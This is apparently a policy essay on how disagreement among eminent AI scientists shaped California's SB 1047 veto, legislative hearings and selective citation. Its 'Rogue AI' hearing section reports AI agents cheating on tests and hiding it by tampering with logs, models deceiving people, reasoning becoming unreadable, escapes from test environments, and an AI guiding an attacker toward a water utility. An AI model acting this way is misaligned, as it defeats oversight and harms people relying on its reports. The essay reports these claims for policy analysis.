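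In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint is fair, though a bill can be too strict on large models and too lax on small ones without contradiction.

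### Four explanations of the veto

Newsom asked for scientific advice and appointed Li, a leading opponent of the bill, to help provide it. Twelve days before the veto, he told a conference in San Francisco that he had to distinguish demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and he worried, as Li had, about a chilling effect on open-source developers. But his veto message did not mention open models, liability or the shutdown rule, which were her main complaints. Most legislators had voted for the bill despite the same disagreement among scientists.

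Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the chamber of commerce and several trade groups. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and quoted research denying any existential threat. Early in his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the veto. But Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Newsom also signed 17 other AI bills within a month, and Wiener had told Lofgren that some of SB 1047's corporate opponents also opposed some or all of the session's other AI bills.

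Eight Democratic members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly opposed the bill, and the wording of Newsom's veto message suggests that their objections reached him. CalChamber summarised Lofgren as supporting rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the veto message contains exactly the same words. Someone in Newsom's office may have borrowed the phrase from her, but officials also use such phrases independently. After the veto, House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* quoted her asking for frameworks "based on empirical data". Pressure from national Democrats also overlapped with lobbying, because NetChoice cited the eight members' letter in its own.

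Many people expected Newsom to run for president, and he may have vetoed the bill to keep the goodwill of rich technology donors. This explanation is hard to test because the same ambition could have led him to sign the bill to win votes. Wiener's office cited polls showing that large majorities supported it.

Internal documents would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. California's departments write confidential reports for the governor on bills awaiting his decision. If those reports compared Li's argument with Bengio's and recommended a veto because the evidence was too thin, that would suggest the scientists' disagreement influenced the decision. The disagreement would more likely have been an excuse if the objections entered the drafts only after meetings with companies or calls from Washington. Newsom's diary and the companies' lobbying reports would show when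 these contacts took place.

In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on transparency, although Hinton and LeCun disagreed as much as before. Their disagreement therefore cannot have been enough by itself to make him reject every law on catastrophic risk, but it may still have made him reject a more demanding one. The comparison can't show whether it did, because SB 53 had dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models and its shutdown rule, and the industry fought it less hard.

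The public evidence suggests that the split among scientists gave Newsom a respectable reason for vetoing the bill, though he had several others. If every eminent scientist had supported it, the veto would have been harder to defend, but it is much less clear that he would have signed.

### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead the state's work on new safeguards, along with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of California's supreme court. Newsom chose none of the four professors who had written in support of the bill, although Russell teaches at Berkeley. Fortune (2024), reporting the appointment, called Li "a vocal opponent" of the bill. Newsom's office, however, described the project as a continuation of a partnership with Berkeley and Stanford that began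 in 2023, which may explain her appointment just as well as her opposition does.

Supporters of SB 1047 could reasonably have feared that the group would recommend little beyond more study, since Bommasani, from the evidence-first camp, was one of its two lead writers. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June.

The group wrote that it was uncertain whether the scientists who warned of the most extreme risks were right, but that if they were, the consequences of doing nothing now would be extremely serious. This is the central argument of the precaution view, although the evidence-first camp had largely written the report. The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report serious incidents.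 All four had been in SB 1047 in some form. The group did not conclude that the state should stop anyone from building or releasing a model.

The group accepted more kinds of evidence than many of the bill's opponents did. NetChoice had argued that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. The group replied in effect that evidence need not come from observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It also accepted simulations, adversarial tests (in which experts try to make a model misbehave), expert analysis and the history of other industries. The group concluded from the secrecy of tobacco and oil companies that a government relying on voluntary disclosure may never see the evidence it is waiting for.

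The final version also reported that evidence that AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and evidence of behaviour relevant to loss of control, had grown since the March draft. The four professors had predicted that rejecting the bill would look like a mistake within a year. Li's group did not call the rejection a mistake and took no position on particular bills, but its account of the risks had moved closer to the professors' view.

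The group also partly accepted Newsom's main objection, agreeing that computing power was an imperfect guide to danger and recommending that it be combined with other measures, but it still considered computing power a useful first filter. Wiener used the group's recommendations to revise SB 53, and Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

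## How legislative hearings weighed conflicting testimony

Newsom received the scientists' arguments through letters, essays and an expert group he appointed. Members of parliaments and councils can question scientists in person. A hearing could be a good place to compare LeCun's reasons with Hinton's, because a member can put one man's argument to the other. But most of the events in this table included only one side of the split.

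| Event | Who spoke | Both sides of the split? | What followed | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate Judiciary subcommittee, July 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Amodei | No | A licensing proposal, but no law | Precaution |
| US Senate Intelligence Committee, September 2023 | LeCun and two political scientists | No | No finding on extinction | None stated |
| House of Lords inquiry, 2023–24 | 41 witnesses | Yes, over several sessions | A report calling fears of extinction exaggerated | Set-aside on extinction, more cautious on catastrophe |
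| Senator Sanders's panel and briefing, April and September 2026 | Hinton and five others who share his concern | No | A bill to ban superintelligent AI | Precaution |
| US Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | Two heads of AI-testing groups, Kokotajlo, a law professor, a cybersecurity executive | No | No agreement on next steps | The chairman took none |
| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Former laboratory staff, four AI companies and many others | Partly | Several bills under consideration | Precaution |

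### Two Senate hearings in 2023

In July 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, questioned Bengio, Russell and Amodei. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. None of the three thought the danger was small, so the senators could spend the session on what kind of regulator to create. That September Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of the most capable models. Congress never passed the proposal.

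Eight weeks after that hearing, LeCun, then at Meta, defended the open release of AI models before the Senate Intelligence Committee. The other two witnesses, Jeffrey Ding and Benjamin Jensen, specialized in international politics and military strategy, so neither was in a position to argue with him about neural networks.

Senators heard both sides together that December, at a closed forum organised by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Bengio and Russell attended, and Ng told the forum that the odds of extinction were one in 10 million. In 2024 Schumer's working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards, which did not require senators to choose between Ng's view and Bengio's. Congress has done little to follow up, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

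### Inquiries that took months

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 witnesses for its inquiry into large language models and reported in February 2024. It concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from more immediate problems. The committee wrote that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were highly likely not to do so within ten.

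The committee's statement seems to set the risk aside, but "highly likely" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. British intelligence analysts use the phrase for a chance of 80 to 90 per cent. By that scale, the statement would leave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade, which is more alarming than Hinton's estimate for thirty years. The committee probably did not mean the phrase so strictly, and a figure would have made its meaning clear.

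The committee was more cautious about catastrophes short of extinction. It thought that one killing thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and it noted that there were no agreed warning signs. It asked the government to require safety tests on high-risk models. It assessed these catastrophes separately from extinction, whereas speakers at other hearings often treated the two as one danger.

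In Canada, Bengio urged a House of Commons committee in February 2024 to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act quickly, with amendments. Other witnesses thought the government should start again because it had drafted the bill poorly and consulted too few people. The committee was still working through the bill when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and the bill died.

An Australian Senate committee on adopting AI recommended in November 2024 that the government pass a dedicated law on high-risk uses that also covers general-purpose systems such as large language models. The committee divided mainly along party lines, with the conservative opposition dissenting. A year later the government decided to rely mostly on existing laws.

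These longer inquiries gave members time to hear critics of every kind. They also show that the scientists' disagreement may matter little once a committee is considering a particular bill, since members can reject a bill over its wording or cost.

### The scientists Sanders invited

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, convened and chaired an event at the Capitol titled "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation" (Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University, 2026). It was not a committee hearing. Two speakers came from Beijing: Xue Lan, dean of the Tsinghua institute, and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal also took part.

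Scott Bessent and Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with President Xi, American and Chinese scientists could also meet, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The panel was also unbalanced in its views on risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four speakers agreed that a risk of 10 to 20 per cent was not overstated.

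In AI Impacts' latest survey, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If Sanders had picked four of those researchers at random, there would have been about a 7 per cent chance (0.51⁴) that all four held that view. The panel's agreement is therefore better evidence of how he chose the speakers than of what the field believes. The panel did show that scientists in Beijing share a worry that some American politicians treat as a Western fashion, which matters to anyone who hopes for a treaty.

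Sanders invited Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, to brief senators privately for an hour on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Thirteen days earlier, his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* had already announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. A briefing like this can persuade colleagues, but it does not test the case for the bill.

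Few of the colleagues Sanders most needed to persuade attended. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Nobody testified under oath or kept an official record, so outsiders depend on what participants told reporters afterwards. Hinton told reporters that forecasts for the arrival of superintelligence had shortened from 30 or 50 years to only a few, and that AI was now designing better AI (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). No public transcript shows whether a senator asked him why LeCun disagrees, or how he answered.

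Sanders does not claim that the scientists are unanimous. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he acknowledged that critics might be right and that AI might develop safely, but said he would rather take precautions, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. He states the precaution view more clearly than any other legislator discussed here. He could take that position without hearing from LeCun, but hearing from him might have helped decide how drastic the precautions should be.

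### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley, who now chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, president of METR, which had investigated the attack, told senators that OpenAI's agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, said that models were already knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals.

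No witness argued, as LeCun does, that good enclosures would have prevented what happened. The most sceptical was Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, who said that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. He described an AI system that had guided an attacker towards the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Ng could have used the example to argue that ordinary engineering works, but no senator is reported to have asked what it implied for the larger dispute.

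The senators themselves disagreed about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, feared that slowing down would let China get ahead. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government which restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. None of the five witnesses was a specialist on China, so the senators had to settle their main disagreement without expert help.

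Gallego also asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen reasoning of this kind in an OpenAI model the year before. Other researchers can check that claim, and it bears on Ng's case because an engineer who cannot follow what a system is doing will find it harder to discover and fix its faults.

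Kokotajlo offered another test. In his testimony, reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed that there was about an even chance of companies automating all of AI research by the end of 2028. He recommended that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research from around half to, for example, 10 per cent. If the companies meant what they said about slowing down, he argued, their measured progress towards automated research would slow, and everyone would know that their appeals were not a ploy for regulatory capture. That is a fair reply to LeCun, but progress might also slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and even a real slowdown would not rule out rules designed to hurt newcomers.

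Researchers could apply such a test only if they had the data. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that companies never reported many incidents. OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언* reported that four companies had voluntarily disclosed 13 escapes from test environments by the end of September.

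Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He preferred to talk about making companies pay when their agents crash a hospital's systems or shut down a bank. His planned bill would hold companies liable if they designed agents recklessly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider going further, with strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure.

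This approach let Hawley act without taking a position on extinction, though liability would do little to deter it. He also rejected an antitrust exemption for the companies, without which they might find it legally risky to agree on a joint slowdown. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

### Whether 1, 10 or 20 per cent matters

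Five days later the New York City Council heard sworn testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Meta appeared voluntarily. Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear even after the city issued a subpoena.

Coxon testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, warned of similar dangers. Company representatives, who sat on a separate panel, emphasised their work on safety. They had reason to play down the danger but did not argue that it was negligible. Press reports of the hearing name no scientist who argued that it was, though the council had scheduled dozens of speakers on 14 panels.

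Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophic scenario. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said. She said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people will keep control of them. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT, and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk.

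Dwyer's answer makes sense if the decision is whether to train a model that might escape control, since hardly anyone would accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. But her three figures do not include Ng's estimate of one in 10 million. Many people would accept a risk that small in exchange for new medicines, so the probability stops mattering only once somebody has established that it is at least 1 per cent. The probability also matters when choosing a remedy, since the $200 billion precaution in the earlier example was worth its cost at 10 per cent but not at 1.

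The number Menin demanded from a policy officer would have been a personal guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it should carry no weight with the council. It also would not have told her much that was new. Anthropic's chief executive had already put the chance of things going very badly at one in four, and an Anthropic employee, Logan Graham, was on the panel.

She might have learned more by asking about Dwyer's own standard. Members could have asked what counts as an extremely strong case for human control, who judges it, and whether OpenAI had made one for the models it was then training. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test less than three months earlier. If the company could not answer, it would have been admitting under oath that it was not meeting the condition it had just set.

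Menin did press Dwyer on one trade-off, Kevin Dugan of the Wall Street Journal reports. She asked why the public should agree with Altman's remark, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible.

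The council was considering bills to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems used in the city, give whistleblowers a share of fines, and create a city-run "kill switch". The case for outside approval and the kill switch depends much more on the size of the danger than the case for disclosure and whistleblower rewards does.

### Who chooses the witnesses

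In the US Congress, a committee's chair picks most of the witnesses, and the minority party can normally invite at least one. This rule gives both parties a say, but it doesn't ensure that a hearing includes scientists on both sides of the dispute, such as Hinton and LeCun, because each party contains people who fear AI and people who do not. Hawley and Kim belong to different parties, yet their hearing had no scientist who thought the danger was exaggerated.

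The choice of witnesses can quickly change members' views. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, warned about superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican, saying that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Transformer welcomed their concern as a sign that they understood the technology. They may have understood it, but they had not heard LeCun's objections that day, and a member who heard them the following week might have changed his mind again.

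Beall also spoke at a House roundtable in April 2026, where Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Tegmark spoke at both of Sanders's events, and Kokotajlo testified in Washington and New York within a week. Committees naturally call back people who explain things well, but a legislator who follows several hearings may take the same few witnesses for a growing number of independent experts, the mistake Goldman warns against.

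House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed emergency legislation and proposed that members meet with the leading AI executives, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. On 29 September he and Trump met executives behind closed doors, and the companies signed voluntary commitments. The next day Hawley's witnesses, who included no one from an AI company, asked for new laws, outside evaluations and more disclosure. The choice of guests probably narrowed the range of remedies proposed, because people tend to recommend remedies they find acceptable.

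Putting one witness from each side on a panel would help, but a panel of only Hinton and LeCun would wrongly suggest that the field consists of two camps. A better panel would add a researcher whose view falls between theirs, such as one who puts the risk at 5 per cent and also expects great benefits. The format is practical, as Bengio and Tegmark showed when they debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell before a Toronto audience in June 2023.

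Members could ask each witness to state the other's best argument and to name a finding that, if it emerged by 2030, would change his own estimate. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did both. In the hearings reviewed here, members mostly asked for warnings, remedies or a numerical estimate. Gallego's question about unreadable reasoning was an exception, and he got a short answer that others can check.

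### How Congress has used the testimony

In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, policy adviser Sam Silverman said that Coxon's resignation was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Senators had questioned Bengio and Russell three years earlier, but Silverman may be right about most members. Few attend hearings outside their own committees, and a post as popular as Coxon's reaches more of them than a subcommittee hearing does.

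By mid-September 2026 members of Congress were split among three positions. Sanders wanted a ban. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a bill that would require developers to test their models with government experts for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, was encouraging her. Members could support that bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Johnson told Congress not to panic, citing the race with China. In press accounts of these events, members who oppose new rules seldom cite LeCun or Ng, which suggests that disagreement among scientists delays legislation less than rivalry with China does.

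Time also mattered, because the House had four legislative days left in September before members went home to campaign, and no bill was close to passing. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, when Sanders intends to bring back his bill. Democratic committee chairs will then choose most of the witnesses.

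## How governments, firms and campaigners choose which scientists to quote

Selective citation means quoting the eminent scientists who support one's position and leaving out equally eminent ones who do not. A committee chair who wants one-sided testimony usually has to let the other party invite at least one witness, but no such rule applies to press releases, speeches or lobbying letters. Few people expect lobbyists to present the other side's case. Selective citation does harm when readers who cannot judge the argument take one scientist's standing as a sign of what the whole field thinks.

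### Titles in the fight over SB 1047

Senator Wiener's office announced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. His staff wrote that "the three most cited machine learning researchers of all time" had repeatedly warned policymakers. They named two of them, the Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio, but did not mention that LeCun had shared the award with them and had dismissed the danger.

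Senator Scott Wiener's office called Hinton and Bengio the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time" and the "Godfathers of AI" when the bill passed the Assembly, when it went to the governor, and when the office responded to the veto. The office named no scientist who opposed the bill.

Neither the nickname "godfather" nor a high citation count separates the two sides. Journalists gave the nickname to all three Turing laureates (Hinton, Bengio and LeCun), and headline writers still use it for LeCun. Citation counts mostly show how many researchers have built on someone's methods. "Deep Learning", a 2015 review article in Nature, is one of Hinton and Bengio's most cited works, and LeCun is its first author.

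Wiener's staff also used better evidence. They cited a survey, apparently the one AI Impacts ran in 2023, in which 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted safety research prioritised more and 73 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups using AI. Those figures reflect the views of many researchers and concern the kind of misuse the bill was meant to prevent, but they do not show how many researchers supported the bill.

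The bill's opponents also cited a scientist by nickname. The day after Li's essay appeared, the state's chamber of commerce published *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. It described her as a renowned computer scientist and a co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, but did not mention her start-up, World Labs, which newspapers had already written about, or any scientist who supported the bill.

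Nine days later Nancy Pelosi announced her opposition and cited Li as "one of the top AI thinkers globally" who was "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". The chamber had used the same words about the "Godmother". Pelosi's staff may have copied them from the chamber, or both may have used another source. In *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Brice (2024) then told Fortune's readers that Pelosi sided with the "Godmother" while the "godfathers" backed the bill. Brice described Li as a Stanford scientist and former Google researcher, again without mentioning World Labs.

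Scientists also cite their own expertise. In their letter supporting the bill, Bengio and colleagues called themselves "senior artificial intelligence technical and policy researchers". TIME quoted their claim to speak "confidently" about the risks as "some of the experts who understand these systems most". Hinton, Bengio and Russell understand neural networks, but so does LeCun, who is equally confident of the opposite view.

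### Research that does not support the claim

Two letters against the bill relied more on research than on famous names. NetChoice and seven other groups told Newsom that the "latest independent academic research" had found no existential threat from language models. Their source was one item about a study from Bath and Darmstadt on ScienceDaily, a site that republishes universities' press releases. The study found that language models do not acquire new skills without instruction. Even if that is right, a criminal could still instruct a model to help with a weapon, which was the first danger in the bill. The coalition also wrote that academics from world-leading universities opposed the bill. Many did, but its footnote cited an analysis by Context Fund, which had signed the letter.

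Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) gave more detailed references when they urged the Speaker of the California Assembly, Robert Rivas, to stop the bill. They wrote that Emily Bender's testimony to a House committee in October 2023 had "directly contradicted many of the assumptions" behind it. Citing an older paper by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, they also wrote that people who study AI safety disagreed about its scope and definitions. They took the evidence-first view and concluded that there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. The scientists they cited came from one side, and they did not mention that Bengio and Russell had warned a Senate subcommittee of grave dangers three months before Bender spoke.

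They also cited a 2023 study by Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues as having "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence". Schaeffer's team found that when an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, the way researchers score the test can create the jump. For example, a test might give a model a point only if it gets all five digits of an answer right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of a point rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump.

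The ability is real whether it appears suddenly or steadily. Steady progress would also make dangerous abilities easier to forecast, which would strengthen the case for the tests that SB 1047 required. The "sparks" phrase came from a separate Microsoft paper on GPT-4, which Schaeffer's team had not examined. Lofgren and Eshoo therefore gave legislators a reference that looked rigorous but did little to support their conclusion.

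### One statement, three policies

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI aloud to the European Parliament (von der Leyen 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address*). Six weeks later, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read it in a speech at the Royal Society (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). *AI: Our Ambition for France*, a report by an advisory body that the French government had set up, discussed it the following March (French Artificial Intelligence Commission 2024).

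| Who used it | How they described the signatories | Doubts they mentioned | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| von der Leyen | "Hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" | None | Quick adoption of the AI Act, and a global panel of experts |
| Sunak | "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" | "some experts think it will never happen at all" | Government testing, a global panel of experts, and no rush to regulate |
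| French commission | "60 AI experts and world-famous personalities" | Its own | Public investment, and tests of the most advanced systems |

Von der Leyen named none of the signatories and did not say that LeCun and other prominent scientists had declined to sign. Her listeners could reasonably have concluded that the field was united.

Sunak was fairer, calling the loss of human control an unlikely, extreme case and telling people not to lose sleep over it. But he named nobody on either side and did not say how many scientists doubted the danger. He could have quoted an expert such as Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, who warned that same day in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often gives results "no better than random".

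A week later, in his speech closing the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*) announced that the "Turing Prize Winner and 'godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio" would chair an international scientific report. He ended by quoting Stephen Hawking, a physicist with no special expertise in AI, who had said AI was likely to be the best or worst thing to happen to humanity.

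The French commission's fifteen members included LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, which publishes open models. The commission listed its members without their employers and explained that the government had appointed them "in a personal capacity". It recommended support for open AI development and a €10 billion fund for French AI. Readers needed to know that two members' companies could benefit.

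In its chapter on whether to fear AI, the commission answered "No" but said people should be vigilant. It misdescribed the warning it was rejecting, a statement on extinction signed by hundreds of people, and its footnote led instead to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. The chapter did not mention that Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement. The commission's main reply was that today's AI will not end humanity, but Hinton and Bengio are mostly worried about future systems.

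The commission also overstated the findings of a study that supported its view. It wrote that generative AI did not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search would. Its source was an experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which small teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with a chatbot's help. The experiment did not cover chemical weapons or the production of any weapon. Despite its conclusion, the commission wanted France to be able to test the most advanced systems in case new risks emerged.

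President Trump cited no scientist when he dismissed extinction risk in the remarks that reporters quoted in September 2026. He therefore cannot be accused of quoting scientists selectively, but he also gave the public no scientific argument to check.

### Two companies

Companies that warn about AI sometimes rely on their own judgement rather than an outside scientist's reputation. Anthropic did so when it told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its harms. Brice quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing, "We believe it is critical to have some framework". Newsom could see from the signature that Amodei had a commercial interest.

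Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI and campaigns against strict rules, quoted the late mathematician John von Neumann in a 2023 essay to suggest that AI developers who warn of disaster are boasting. Von Neumann had said of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". The remark was about nuclear weapons and gives no reason to think AI is safe. Andreessen left out von Neumann's 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", in which he worried that technology was becoming too powerful for the world's political institutions.

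One letter and one essay are too few to show how either company usually argues.

### False balance

A writer who wants to avoid selective citation may quote one scientist from each side. If nearly all scientists agree, this creates false balance, the impression that the field is evenly divided. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were contributing to warming and that natural causes alone explained it, although climate scientists were far from evenly divided.

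Goldman's reasoning about experts explains why a balanced panel can mislead. An editor who always invites one guest from each side will do so whether half the field doubts a claim or only 3 per cent does, so the audience learns that both views exist but not how common each is.

Pairing Hinton with LeCun can be misleading, depending on the question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk of extinction or a comparable outcome at 10 per cent or more, so an even pairing is roughly accurate on whether the risk is that high. It is misleading on whether there is anything to worry about, because more than three-quarters of respondents in Field's smaller survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while LeCun has "zero concerns". A journalist can avoid misleading readers by reporting the spread of opinion from a survey and then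 quoting scientists to explain their reasons.

### A test for readers

Someone who meets an eminent name in a policy paper can ask five questions:

1. What exactly did the scientist say or find, and does it support the sentence it is attached to?
2. Did the scientist become eminent for work on this question or on another one?
3. Which equally eminent scientists disagree, and did the author mention them?
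4. What would the scientist gain from the policy, and did the author disclose it?
5. Would the argument still persuade anyone if the name were missing?

The last question is the most useful one to ask about Li's essay as the chamber of commerce presented it. Her worry about students who need access to open models makes sense whoever expresses it. Her warning about a "kill switch" was a claim about the bill's wording, and anyone could see from the final text that it was mistaken. Readers who judged the essay only by the label "Godmother of AI" would have accepted or rejected both points together.

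### Whether the names change decisions

Politicians may quote a scientist because the scientist persuaded them, or because they had already decided and wanted support. Some dates point to the second explanation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement on extinction, though the statement may have encouraged parliamentarians to finish the law. Britain announced the first £100 million for its AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the statement. It announced the Bletchley summit and its AI Safety Institute afterwards, so the statement could have influenced those two decisions.

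After the veto, Wiener claimed that scientists had played a much larger role, saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted SB 1047. He did not name them, so outsiders cannot check which clauses they wrote.

When SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's follow-up to SB 1047, passed in September 2025, his office credited its contents to a working group of "some of the world's leading AI experts". Fei-Fei Li, the best-known scientific opponent of SB 1047, had helped lead that group. Wiener turned to these experts after those who backed SB 1047 had failed to win the governor's signature, which suggests that he chose them partly for political effect. But he also changed SB 53 to follow the group's recommendations.

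Historians may eventually be able to tell from drafts and internal advice whether a scientist's argument influenced a decision or was quoted to support one already made. The argument could have affected the choice if officials discussed it while they were still comparing options, but it probably did not if the scientist's name first appeared in the speechwriter's draft, after ministers had decided.

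## What experiments show about the public and officials

Documents showing whether a scientist changed a minister's mind may not become available for decades. Experiments can measure scientists' influence on opinion sooner, by randomly assigning people to hear different scientists and then comparing the groups' views. The most useful experiment would show some people Hinton's warning, others LeCun's dismissal and others both, and then ask everyone which AI laws they support. Searches of research databases and the web found no such experiment on the public or on officials. The available evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns AI but doesn't include scientists who contradict one another, and the rest concerns experts in other fields.

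### Messages about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI, which had 10,800 participants in three rounds between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for half of the second round, who were British. They read five short news items that were all about existential risk, all about present harms such as bias, or all about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

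The items about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first round and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second round, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. In the third round, which had more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. People in that round thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones and rated the two about equally serious.

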